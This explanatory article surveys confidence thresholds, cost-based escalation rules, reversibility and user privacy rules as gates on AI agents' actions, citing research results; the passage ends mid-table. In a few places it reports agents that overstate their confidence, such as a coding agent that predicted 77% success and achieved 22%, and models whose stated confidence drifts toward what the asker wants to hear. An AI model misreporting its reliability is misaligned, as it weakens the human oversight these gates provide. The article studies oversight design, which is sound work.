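# Confidence thresholds and user-set privacy rules as controls on AI agents

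## What the two controls are and where they act

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mail program, a web browser or a bank's payment service, that carries out a task by taking actions over many steps. An action is one tool call, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and a run is the whole sequence of steps on one task. Because an action changes something outside the conversation, a mistake can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer, so developers have built checks that apply after the agent picks an action and before it takes effect.

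One such check is a confidence threshold, which allows an action only if the estimated probability that it is right is high enough. Another is a privacy rule, which is a user's instruction about what data an agent may read, use or disclose, for what purpose and to whom. It differs from the privacy policy that a company publishes. Software checks each action against the rule. Both controls can be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

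AI assistants that read a user's mail, keep her calendar and pay her bills are now consumer products. Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026, passed 10 million downloads in little over a month, according to *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (Hindustan Times). Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* describes Google's Gemini Spark, which does similar work across mail, documents and calendar. These agents are of little use without private data, so their makers have had to decide what an agent with access to an account may do. For example, a user can give Muse access to her email without letting it send any, according to *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* (Tom's Guide).

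### One action at the gate

Suppose the electricity company mails a bill for $84. The agent reads it and proposes to pay the company $84 on the due date. A gate is a check between this proposal and its execution. It lets the action run, blocks it or escalates it, which means passing the decision to a person, a stronger model or a further check.

The gate needs three inputs. The first is confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the action is right. Here it might be 0.96, because the agent has paid this company before and the amount is typical. The second is consequence, the size of the harm if the action is wrong, which is small for an $84 bill that the company could refund. The third is the user's rules, which let the agent use her account details to pay companies she has paid before. None of these blocks the payment, so it runs.

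If the bill had been for $840, the confidence might have dropped to 0.6 and the consequence would have grown, so the gate would have sent a question to her phone. If the agent had proposed giving her account details to a company she had never dealt with, the gate would have blocked the action at any confidence level.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts a gate of this kind into one line:

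escalate if and only if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds the agent's budget

Here p is the estimated probability of success and τ is the execution threshold, the confidence above which an action runs without further checks. The right value of τ depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with the inconvenience of asking. Because the conditions are joined by "or", an irreversible action does not pass the gate even when p is 0.99.

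Many commercial gates are simpler. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the company's assistant Work stops before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an outside system. The user then approves that one action or allows the function for the rest of the session. The type of action triggers the stop, and no probability is involved. Docker, which makes software for running agents, lets users list allowed and denied tool calls, and a denial always overrides a permission.

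An agent without a gate still has an implicit threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, point out that every tool call is an implicit choice to act instead of asking. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded how often each model escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at about 53% accuracy, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither figure appears in any setting that a user could see. An explicit gate replaces the implicit threshold with one that somebody chose.

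### Right and permitted

A confidence estimate indicates whether an action is likely to be right, while a privacy rule specifies whether the user permits it, regardless of whether it is right.

Suppose a user's landlord writes to ask for proof of income. The agent finds her latest payslip, which is what he wants, and proposes to attach it to a reply, with a confidence of 0.97. But she has a rule that salary documents go to nobody until she has agreed. The rule blocks the action, and would block it even if the agent were more accurate.

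Suppose a colleague asks the agent when the user is free on Thursday. The user's privacy rules let the agent tell colleagues which hours are free. But the calendar has two entries that may be the same call recorded in different time zones, and the confidence that the reply is right is 0.55, so a permitted reply would still be little more reliable than a coin toss.

The remedies differ too. The agent can settle the time zones by checking the original invitation, but only the user can give consent. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for handing work between people and agents, has an agent record a reason when it declines to act, and lists "insufficient evidence" separately from "policy conflict" and "authority boundary".

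Privacy rules need a check separate from the confidence score. If one score covered both, with a "right" action defined as one the user would approve of, a prohibition would hold only with some probability. A good estimator should give a forbidden disclosure low confidence, but one trained on many users, most of whom do send payslips to landlords, could rate the reply highly despite this user's rule. Rules can't replace the confidence threshold either, because nobody can list in advance which of her calendar entries are mistaken.

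How consequential an action is matters for both controls, and it is a property of the action itself. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which the system's designer decides, from whether the action can be undone, which depends on the tool. For example, a sent email can't be unsent, even if a person approved it.

### Autonomy as a design choice

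The distinction between a system's permissions and its abilities took some time to reach AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea vehicles to the car industry's levels for self-driving. Scales like the car industry's often combine ability and permission, so a more capable machine is automatically assigned a higher level.

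*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. It sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and execution with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck or is about to take a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and press an off switch. The same model with the same tools can work at any of the five levels.

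A gate mostly makes the user an approver, but she can choose different levels for different actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of a user who always lets the company's model, Claude, read her calendar but wants to approve each invitation it sends. This only works if the gate can identify which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues list that as an open problem.

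Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that the five roles come with no procedure for choosing among them. Their own procedure, written for the oil company ExxonMobil, starts by rating what the agent can do, and that rating caps the autonomy it may have. Reviewers then lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If no level is acceptable, the application needs a redesign. They compare the agent to an employee who is able to do a task but must still get a signature first. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) identifies a further problem in workplaces, where the person who uses an agent is often not the one who chose its level or the one who answers for its mistakes.

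In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (OpenAI, December 2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues left open how far permission should follow from proven reliability. They thought some decisions were too important to delegate if there was even a small chance of error. For other decisions, settling the question requires a measure of reliability that a gate can apply to each action.

### Calibration and discrimination

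Confidence numbers can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If it is perfect, 80% of the actions rated at 80% turn out right. Discrimination is how well the number separates successes from failures. A method can do much better on one than the other. In an invented example, the assistant proposes ten actions, seven of which turn out right, and three methods each assign a confidence to every action.

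| Proposed action | Outcome | Flat | Graded | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the electricity bill | right | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pay the phone bill | right | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accept a lunch invitation | right | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| File a receipt | right | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Decline a sales call | right | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Move the dentist's appointment | right | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
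| Send a colleague the free hours | right | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Pay the plumber's second invoice | wrong (a duplicate) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Book a call for 9 a.m. | wrong (time zone) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Reply to "Anna" | wrong (another Anna) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The flat method reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for gating. A threshold of 60% lets all ten actions run, including the duplicate payment, and a threshold of 80% stops all ten, including the electricity bill. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a model that always reports 60%.

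The graded method is nearly calibrated and also separates successes from failures, though imperfectly. The inflated method is badly calibrated, since it gives 85% to three actions that all fail, but it ranks every success above every failure. A threshold of 0.9 would separate them without error, if the user knew to choose it. If she picked 0.8 because 80% sounded safe, every action would run. So discrimination limits how well any threshold can do, and calibration determines whether she can set one from the stated confidence alone, without a record of past outcomes.

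Expected calibration error is one of three standard measures researchers use. As computed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), it sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. The best possible score is 0. The flat method scores 0, the graded one 0.025 and the inflated one 0.29. The result depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that this choice can change which method scores best.

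The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination. The flat method scores 0.21, the graded 0.12 and the inflated 0.22. The inflated method scores slightly worse than the useless flat one because its miscalibration raises the score by more than its sorting lowers it.

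AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting as half. The flat method gets 0.5, which is chance, the graded one 0.86, and the inflated one a perfect 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so rescaling them doesn't change it. Recalibration can therefore fix the inflated method but not the flat one.

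Real agents can do badly on both counts. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a coding agent succeeded on 22% of its tasks but predicted a 77% success rate. Its AUROC was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

Calibrated confidence in each action does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run. Lin and colleagues give the example of a two-step run in which one toss of a fair coin decides both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% is a calibrated confidence for each. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the whole run, but the run succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. Steps in a real run depend on each other in similar ways. For example, if an agent misreads an invoice, both the payment and the email confirming it will be wrong.

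### Coverage, misses and false alarms

Coverage is the share of actions the gate lets run directly. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. If the three wrong actions in the example count as harmful, the gate performs as follows.

| Method and threshold | Coverage | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
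| Flat, 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Flat, 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Graded, 0.6 or 0.9 | 50% | 0% | 29% |
| Inflated, 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Inflated, 0.9 | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Papers use different names for these rates. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), for instance, reports coverage as an "auto-clear rate". The same rates apply to privacy rules. A rule about salary documents causes a false alarm if it stops the agent from sending a payslip to the user's accountant when the user would have approved it. A miss occurs if the check overlooks her salary because the agent typed it into the body of an email.

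The miss rate counts only harmful actions, so a large number of harmless ones can't mask the gate's failures. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful and the gate stops 5 of those and no others. Then 99.5% of the actions that run are harmless, but the miss rate is 50%. High-consequence actions are rare in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a gate could allow all of those with little effect on its overall accuracy.

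A higher threshold lowers the miss rate but causes more false alarms, and how many more depends on discrimination. Yona and colleagues quantify this tradeoff for factual questions, where they find AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model starts with a 25% error rate. At an AUROC of 0.71, reducing errors to 5% means discarding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. If the bill-paying assistant's estimator had an AUROC near 0.71, its user would have to approve about half of the actions it was going to get right anyway.

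## How the cost of a mistake sets the confidence required

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) covers pattern recognition systems that can either assign an input to a class or reject it, leaving it undecided. Rejecting more inputs means fewer errors but more undecided cases. Under Chow's rule, which gives the best tradeoff, the system calculates the expected cost of its best guess and rejects the input if a rejection would cost less.

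Suppose a machine sorts letters by postcode and can hand any letter to a clerk instead. If a misrouted letter costs ten times as much as a handoff, the machine should sort a letter only when its reading of the postcode is more than 90% likely to be correct. In general, the threshold is 1 − c, where c is the cost of a handoff as a fraction of the cost of an error (0.1 in this example). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a broader version for cases where some errors cost more than others. The best guess is then the one with the lowest expected loss, which isn't always the most probable one.

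Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied the same reasoning to a software assistant. His program, LookOut, read each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask her whether she wanted that, or do nothing. Each option has one value if she wants to schedule something and another if she doesn't. The example below uses invented values on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

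| Option | She wants the service | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of its values if she wants the service and if she doesn't, weighted by their probabilities. If the probability that she wants the service is p, acting is worth p, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1p, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p. So doing nothing is best when p is below 29%, asking is best from 29% to 89%, and acting is best above that. If LookOut couldn't ask, it would do best to act when p is above 62.5%.

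The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the agent needs a higher probability that she wants help before it acts. When she is in a hurry, missing out on help is worse for her, so the threshold is lower.

### The rule for an agent

An agent on a task mostly chooses between acting and asking. Let p be its confidence that an action is right, L the loss if the action is wrong, and q the loss from asking someone to review it. The reviewer catches a share r of the mistakes.

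If the agent acts directly, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the user pays q whatever happens, and the reviewer still misses a share 1 − r of the mistakes, so the expected cost is q + (1 − p)(1 − r)L. Acting directly is cheaper when

(1 − p)L < q + (1 − p)(1 − r)L

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves (1 − p)rL < q. The left side is now the loss that a review would be expected to prevent, so the agent should ask only if that is more than the review costs. Solving for p gives the execution threshold:

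p > 1 − q/(rL)

The formula assumes that the reviewer never stops a correct action and that a caught mistake costs nothing. With a perfect reviewer (r = 1), it is Chow's formula with c = q/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that for calibrated confidence this is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost.

If a question costs the user 50 cents' worth of attention, the thresholds are as follows.

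| Loss from a mistake | Reviewer catches all mistakes | Reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 90% | 50% |
| $50 | 99% | 95% |
| $500 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

L is the cost of correcting the mistake, which can be much less than the amount of money involved. The agent was 96% sure about the $84 electricity bill. If correcting a wrong payment would take a phone call that the user would pay $10 to avoid, L is $10 and the threshold with a perfect reviewer is 95%, so the agent pays. If she could never get the money back, L would be $84 and the threshold 99.4%, so the agent would have to ask.

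In the right-hand column, a worse reviewer leads to a lower threshold only because asking for review becomes less useful. An action that is 80% likely to be right and would cost $5 if wrong has an expected loss of $1 if the agent runs it directly. Asking a perfect reviewer costs 50 cents and removes that whole loss. Asking a reviewer who catches a fifth of mistakes also costs 50 cents but removes only 20 cents of the loss, so the user is better off if the agent doesn't ask. But the action is no safer than before, and its expected loss is still $1.

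A poor reviewer is a bigger problem when the possible loss is large. If an action is 90% likely to be right and a mistake would cost $500, acting directly has an expected loss of $50. Asking the poor reviewer lowers the expected cost only to $40.50. If the action would save the user just $10 of work, she would do best to have the agent drop it. Horvitz's third option, doing nothing, therefore still matters for agents, because when a gate can only run an action or ask about it, both options will sometimes be bad.

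The formula also changes if the agent hands over the decision entirely instead of asking for a check. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a small model that can pass its task to a stronger one, which then produces its own answer. When the small model is about to finish, it should hand over if its confidence is below h − q/L, where h is the stronger model's accuracy, q is the cost of a handover and L is the loss from a mistake. If the stronger model is right 95% of the time and a handover costs 50 cents, the threshold is 85% for a $5 mistake and 94.9% for a $500 one. It never exceeds 95%, however large the loss, because the stronger model starts afresh and can get wrong what the small model had right. Above 95% confidence, handing over makes a mistake more likely.

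### Why one threshold doesn't suit every action

Suppose a gate requires 90% confidence for every action. An action with 95% confidence and a possible loss of $500 then runs, and the user takes on an expected loss of $25 to avoid a question that would cost her 50 cents. If the gate requires 99.9% for every action, it also stops an action with 95% confidence and a possible loss of $5, and she spends 50 cents on a question to avoid an expected loss of 25 cents. No single threshold avoids both errors. Chow's rule allows the threshold to vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rule with a rejection cost that depends on the case, so the threshold also depends on the case.

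Miscalibration also does more damage when the loss is large. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent that overstates its confidence by a fixed amount in effect lowers its threshold by that amount. With a perfect reviewer, this adds at most the overstatement multiplied by L to the expected cost of an action. Overconfidence of 5 percentage points therefore adds at most 25 cents when the loss is $5, and at most $25 when it is $500. An estimator may also be more overconfident about some kinds of action than others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class of input do better. Its evidence comes from classifying remote-sensing images, but the argument would apply equally to an agent that is reliable with calendars and unreliable with invoices.

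An agent can also be told what mistakes cost and left to decide without the formula. In their escalation tests, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, chose the option with the lower expected cost 62% of the time without this information and 64% with it. When it could also reason at length before choosing, it reached 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with the cost information alone, and to 87% with more reasoning as well. One line of ordinary code can compare p with 1 − q/(rL) without error, so it makes sense to leave the model only the estimates.

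### Whether a mistake can be undone

L depends heavily on reversibility. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what it takes to undo them. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Some changes can be reversed exactly, usually with little effort. For others the agent can only compensate, for example by paying a fee to cancel a booking, and some can't be remedied at all. Once the agent has taken an action of the last two kinds, no algorithm can avoid the loss, so the only remedy is to change the tools beforehand. For instance, a mail program that holds each message for ten minutes before sending it lowers L for every email the agent writes, provided that someone checks the messages during that time.

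*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A public message fails the last condition even if the agent can delete it, because the people who read it still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every intended disclosure to outsiders in the highest of their five classes.

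Undoing an agent's action can also cause damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the later change. A merge that compared the versions kept both changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but could not resolve overlapping edits.

It is also hard to say in advance which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use, judging that 62% change nothing and putting 21% in the highest class. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI system's help, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the tools as harder to undo. Some disagreements were about whether to count what outsiders might have noticed, and others were about who could carry out the recovery. A review by one co-author is weak evidence about which labels are right, but it suggests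 that a gate shouldn't treat such labels as fact.

Reversibility and severity are different. Deleting a shopping list is irreversible but hardly matters, while a large payment to the wrong account may be returned after a week, too late for the user to buy the house it was meant for. In the formula, reversibility matters only because it affects L. Many gates nevertheless treat irreversibility as a separate trigger. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that contact people, requires approval for irreversible actions such as transferring funds, however confident the agent is. This amounts to setting L at infinity for those actions. The rule is sensible where nobody can estimate the loss, but it also makes agents ask for needless approval of harmless actions such as deleting a shopping list.

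Waghmare and Sufi's replay of 2,158 recorded agent runs gives some idea of the tradeoff between stopping attacks and asking questions. It included 29 runs in which an attacker got an agent to take an identifiable harmful action, and 1,209 harmless runs. Asking about every action that changes something would have stopped 18 of the 29 attacks, with 1,895 questions in the harmless runs. Asking only about high-severity actions would have cut the questions to 1,087 but stopped only 9 attacks. Their own gate would have stopped all 29, with 1,904 questions. Once the agent has read any data, this gate puts any action that can send data out in the highest class, unless every destination is on an approved list. The 11 additional attacks it stopped, compared with asking about every change, were all caught because it counts visiting a web page as a way to leak data. Its finer classes of action didn't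 reduce the number of questions.

### CASEL

If actions differ in both loss and reversibility, a gate can vary its response as well as its threshold. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that does this, with six responses to a proposed action: run it directly, verify it with a further automatic check, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), ask the user what she meant, ask a person for approval, or abstain.

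CASEL first estimates the probability that the action will fail. It then estimates the consequence on a scale from 0 to 1, starting from a fixed severity for each tool and adjusting for details such as the amount of money or the number of records. If the user's request is too ambiguous, it asks her what she meant. If the evidence is out of date and can be refreshed, it checks again. Otherwise it picks the response with the lowest total cost:

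cost = (share of mistakes that remain) × (probability of failure) × (consequence) + computing cost + cost to the user

The available responses depend on whether an action can be reversed. A sandbox makes sense only for a change that can be reversed or rehearsed, and approval is only for actions that can't be exactly undone. The next table applies the simulation's settings to three invented actions, each with a 20% chance of failure.

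| Response | Search (consequence 0.05) | Edit a record (0.4) | Transfer money (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run directly | **0.010** | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| Verify | 0.024 | 0.054 | 0.096 |
| Sandbox | not available | **0.045** | not available |
| Ask for approval | not available | not available | **0.061** |

The search runs directly, the edit goes to the sandbox, and the transfer goes to a person. A gate based only on the 20% would treat all three alike.

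Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation repeated with 20 random seeds. Each repetition had 6,000 runs of 20 actions, or 120,000 test actions. They counted a run as harmful if at least one action with a consequence of 0.45 or more went wrong. The first row of the table had no gate, and the gates in the other rows all had the same computing budget. Those in the middle three rows each ranked actions by a single number and gave the highest-ranked actions the strongest response available.

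| Gate | Harmful runs | Average harm per run | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.76% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Ranked by probability of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Ranked by consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Ranked by probability × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

Taking consequence into account more than halved the share of harmful runs. CASEL's more elaborate calculation didn't reduce harm further, and multiplying the two estimates did slightly better. But CASEL saved people time, because it asked for approval an average of 1.7 times in a run of 20 actions, compared with 2.5 times for multiplying. Ranking by consequence alone gave the fewest harmful runs but more harm on average than multiplying, because it used checks on serious actions that were very likely to be right.

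When Zhang and colleagues removed routing by reversibility, the share of harmful runs rose to 15.53%, about the same as with the gate that ignored consequence. They conclude that matching the response to reversibility accounts for most of the gain. But this version of CASEL could only verify, without the sandbox or human approval, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing the right response from the benefit of having stronger responses available.

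Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each response works rather than measuring it. They set verification to remove 58% of failures, the sandbox 85% and human approval 96%. Human approval therefore has r = 0.96 in the formula, but a real user with a phone full of requests may be much less careful. When they halved the effectiveness of every response, CASEL's rate of harmful runs tripled to 21.0%, still below the 24.3% for the gate ranked by probability of failure. The mix of actions is also artificial, since 14% of the simulated actions are irreversible, compared with 0.8% in Anthropic's sample of real tool calls. The ranking of the gates is therefore more credible than any of the percentages. Zhang and colleagues plan tests with real tools but haven't run them.

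In another test, the user's instructions left something out for 10% of the actions, so even a correctly executed action could be wrong. Verification and sandboxes can't detect this problem, because the action itself is executed correctly. With a signal for ambiguity, CASEL asked the user to clarify in about a tenth of cases, and 8.4% of runs were harmful. Without the signal, 18.5% of runs were harmful with the same amount of computation.

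### Cumulative risk budgets

The thresholds so far apply to each action separately, but *DreamGuard* (2026) points out that an action can look harmless by itself and still contribute to a harmful outcome later in the run. One response is to give the whole run a risk budget. A gate can add up probability times consequence for each action, and no longer run actions directly once the total reaches a limit. This sum over all the actions in a run is the run's expected harm, even when the actions depend on each other.

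When Zhang and colleagues added such a budget to CASEL, harmful runs rose from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of computation. The budget tended to run out late in a run, and the gate then used its checks on whatever actions came next, including those with very little risk, which left fewer checks for the dangerous ones.

The budget also failed to guarantee a limit on harm, because that would require the gate never to underestimate the risk of an action it runs directly. Calibrated estimates are right on average, so individual estimates are often too low. In the simulation, they were too low for 54% of the actions that ran directly. The budget also didn't cover mistakes that checks missed, and these caused about half of the total harm.

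*DreamGuard* gives each proposed action a risk score that depends on everything the agent has done so far in the run. Adding up separate scores for each action could miss risks that arise from the combination. Suppose an agent tells one person the user's street, another her working hours and a third that she lives alone. Each message might deserve a score near zero, and the sum would also be near zero, but a burglar with all three facts could work out when her home is likely to be empty.

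### Who sets the two costs

Someone has to choose the values of q and L in the formula. LookOut let users either enter the value of each outcome, from which it calculated two thresholds, or set the thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that a threshold chosen directly still implies some view of how bad each outcome would be. A user who sets a 90% threshold, assuming the reviewer catches every mistake, is implicitly treating a mistake as ten times as bad as a question.

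The cost of asking varies from minute to minute. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid an interruption in different situations. Their software then estimated how likely a user was to be in each situation and averaged the costs, weighted by those probabilities. If an interruption costs a user 10 cents when she is free and $5 in a meeting, and there is a 20% chance that she is in a meeting, the expected cost is $1.08. The drawback is that the software had to monitor the user through her calendar, her typing and, where available, a camera and microphone.

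Because q is higher when the user is busy, the agent also does more without asking at those times. If a question costs $5, the agent takes any action that could lose up to $5, however low its confidence. Waiting until the user is free is often better, and Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) include that option in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. They separate the cost of notifying a person from the cost of her answering and the cost of delay. They also consider several agents that share one person's attention, where a question from one agent can hold up a more urgent question from another. They prove that no policy that considers each task separately is optimal. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask.

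L is harder to set, so designers often use rough levels instead of dollars. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives tools a penalty of 0, 1 or 4 for low, medium or high risk, and argues that the exact numbers matter less than their order and a wide gap before the top level. Such levels may be enough for choosing the safer of two tools, but the threshold 1 − q/(rL) depends on the actual ratio of the two costs.

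Even an accurate L may not match what the user wants. The formula minimises the average cost, so it treats a 0.1% chance of losing $500 the same as losing 50 cents. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews evidence that most people are averse to risk and would pay more than 50 cents to avoid that chance. A user who would pay $2 is behaving as if the loss were $2,000, which raises her threshold from 99.9% to 99.975%. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent can either act as the user's proxy and copy her attitude to risk, or be a standard tool whose developer sets or limits that attitude. Copying her attitude requires knowing it, and they warn that people's choices in hypothetical questions don't predict what they actually do.

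A user's settings are harder to defend as a proxy for the loss from a mistake when someone else bears that loss. Suppose an agent proposes to email a client a report, and there is a 5% chance that the attachment contains a colleague's medical details. Sending those details would cause the user $5 worth of embarrassment and the colleague $500 worth of harm. If L includes only the user's loss, the threshold is 90% and the agent sends the email. If L also includes the colleague's loss, the threshold is 99.9% and the agent asks first. Settings that accurately reflect the user's own losses can therefore give the wrong answer.

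*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this an externality of action, after the economists' term for harm to people outside a transaction. The usual remedies are regulation in advance and liability afterwards. The American test for negligence closely resembles the asking rule. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the test to two opinions by Judge Learned Hand about tugboats, one of which concerned whether a shipping line should have kept someone aboard a moored barge. Under Hand's formula, a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of an accident times the loss. With a perfect reviewer, that is the condition for asking, q < (1 − p)L, except that a court would also count the colleague's loss. The duty may apply to developers as well as users, since *Operational Agency* (2026) holds that a court can assess whether a developer took reasonable care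 in deciding to leave out a safeguard.

Liability only works if injured people can trace the harm to someone. They usually have no contract with the agent's user or developer, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that any remedy they have then comes from the common law. When several agents cause the harm together, it is unsettled how the common law would interact with the contracts between the companies.

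A gate can also account for an action's effects on other people before any harm occurs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists such effects among the reasons to review an action, and Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend a checkpoint before any action that affects someone other than the person who delegated it. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, only 2 clearly described a way to repair the damage after an action goes wrong, and only 1 a way for the people affected to challenge what the agent had done.

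## How an agent's confidence is estimated and how well it predicts success

A gate needs a value of p to compare with its threshold. A developer can estimate p from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it generates, a confidence score in the model's output, agreement between repeated attempts, activity inside the network, or a separate assessor. Researchers developed most of these methods for single answers to single questions, and the methods often work less well for agents.

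### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every token that could come next. The probabilities of the tokens in an action are therefore available without extra computation, though the makers of closed models often don't reveal them. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text, but the product shrinks as the text gets longer. A 100-token email with a probability of 97% for each token gets 5%, while a five-token command to delete a file, at 80% each, gets 33%. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, an average that removes the effect of length. It gives 97% for the email and 80% for the deletion.

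A confidence score based on token probabilities measures how predictable the wording is. As Lin and colleagues point out, "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so a model that divides its probability between them looks uncertain about the answer even though only the phrasing is in doubt. The score can also be high when the action is wrong. If an agent copies the amount from a duplicate invoice, every digit may have a probability near 1 even though the payment is a mistake.

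A run contains many actions, so scoring the whole run also requires a way to combine their scores. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared several ways on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks, three of them in customer service. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, one score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over the run and 0.23 when taken from the first action alone. An AUROC below 0.5 means that failed runs tended to score higher than successful ones. This was the case for 91 of the 240 combinations of score, model and task set, and no way of combining the scores worked in every case.

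### Stated confidence

A developer can ask the model for a probability. This adds a few tokens to each action and works with any model. In a common variant, the developer gives the model its own finished work, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

Lin and colleagues review evidence that models' stated confidence levels tend to be high, round numbers, that they change with the wording of the question, and that training on human preferences can make models more overconfident. Models produce these numbers the same way they produce any other text. The numbers can therefore match success rates on average without reflecting the computation behind a particular action, and they can shift towards what the person asking seems to want to hear.

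In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, the "True" variant had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on general tool-use tasks. On the airline tasks, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66, depending on the model. The airline figures are imprecise because there were only 50 tasks, but they suggest that a score that works in one domain may not work in another.

### Agreement between repeated attempts

If an agent does a task several times and gets the same result each time, the result is more likely to be right. With short answers, software can group the attempts by meaning and count how many fall in the largest group. Actions are harder to compare because different database queries can return the same records, and a repeated query can return different records if the database has changed in between.

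Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times and compared the runs by the tools the agent used, its last message, and whether a separate model judged two runs to have the same outcome.

| Source of the score | Extra work per task | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment | one reading of the run | 0.69 |
| Agreement on tools used | three more runs | 0.71 |
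| Agreement on the last message | three more runs, six text comparisons | 0.60 |
| Agreement on the outcome | three more runs, three judgements | 0.69 |

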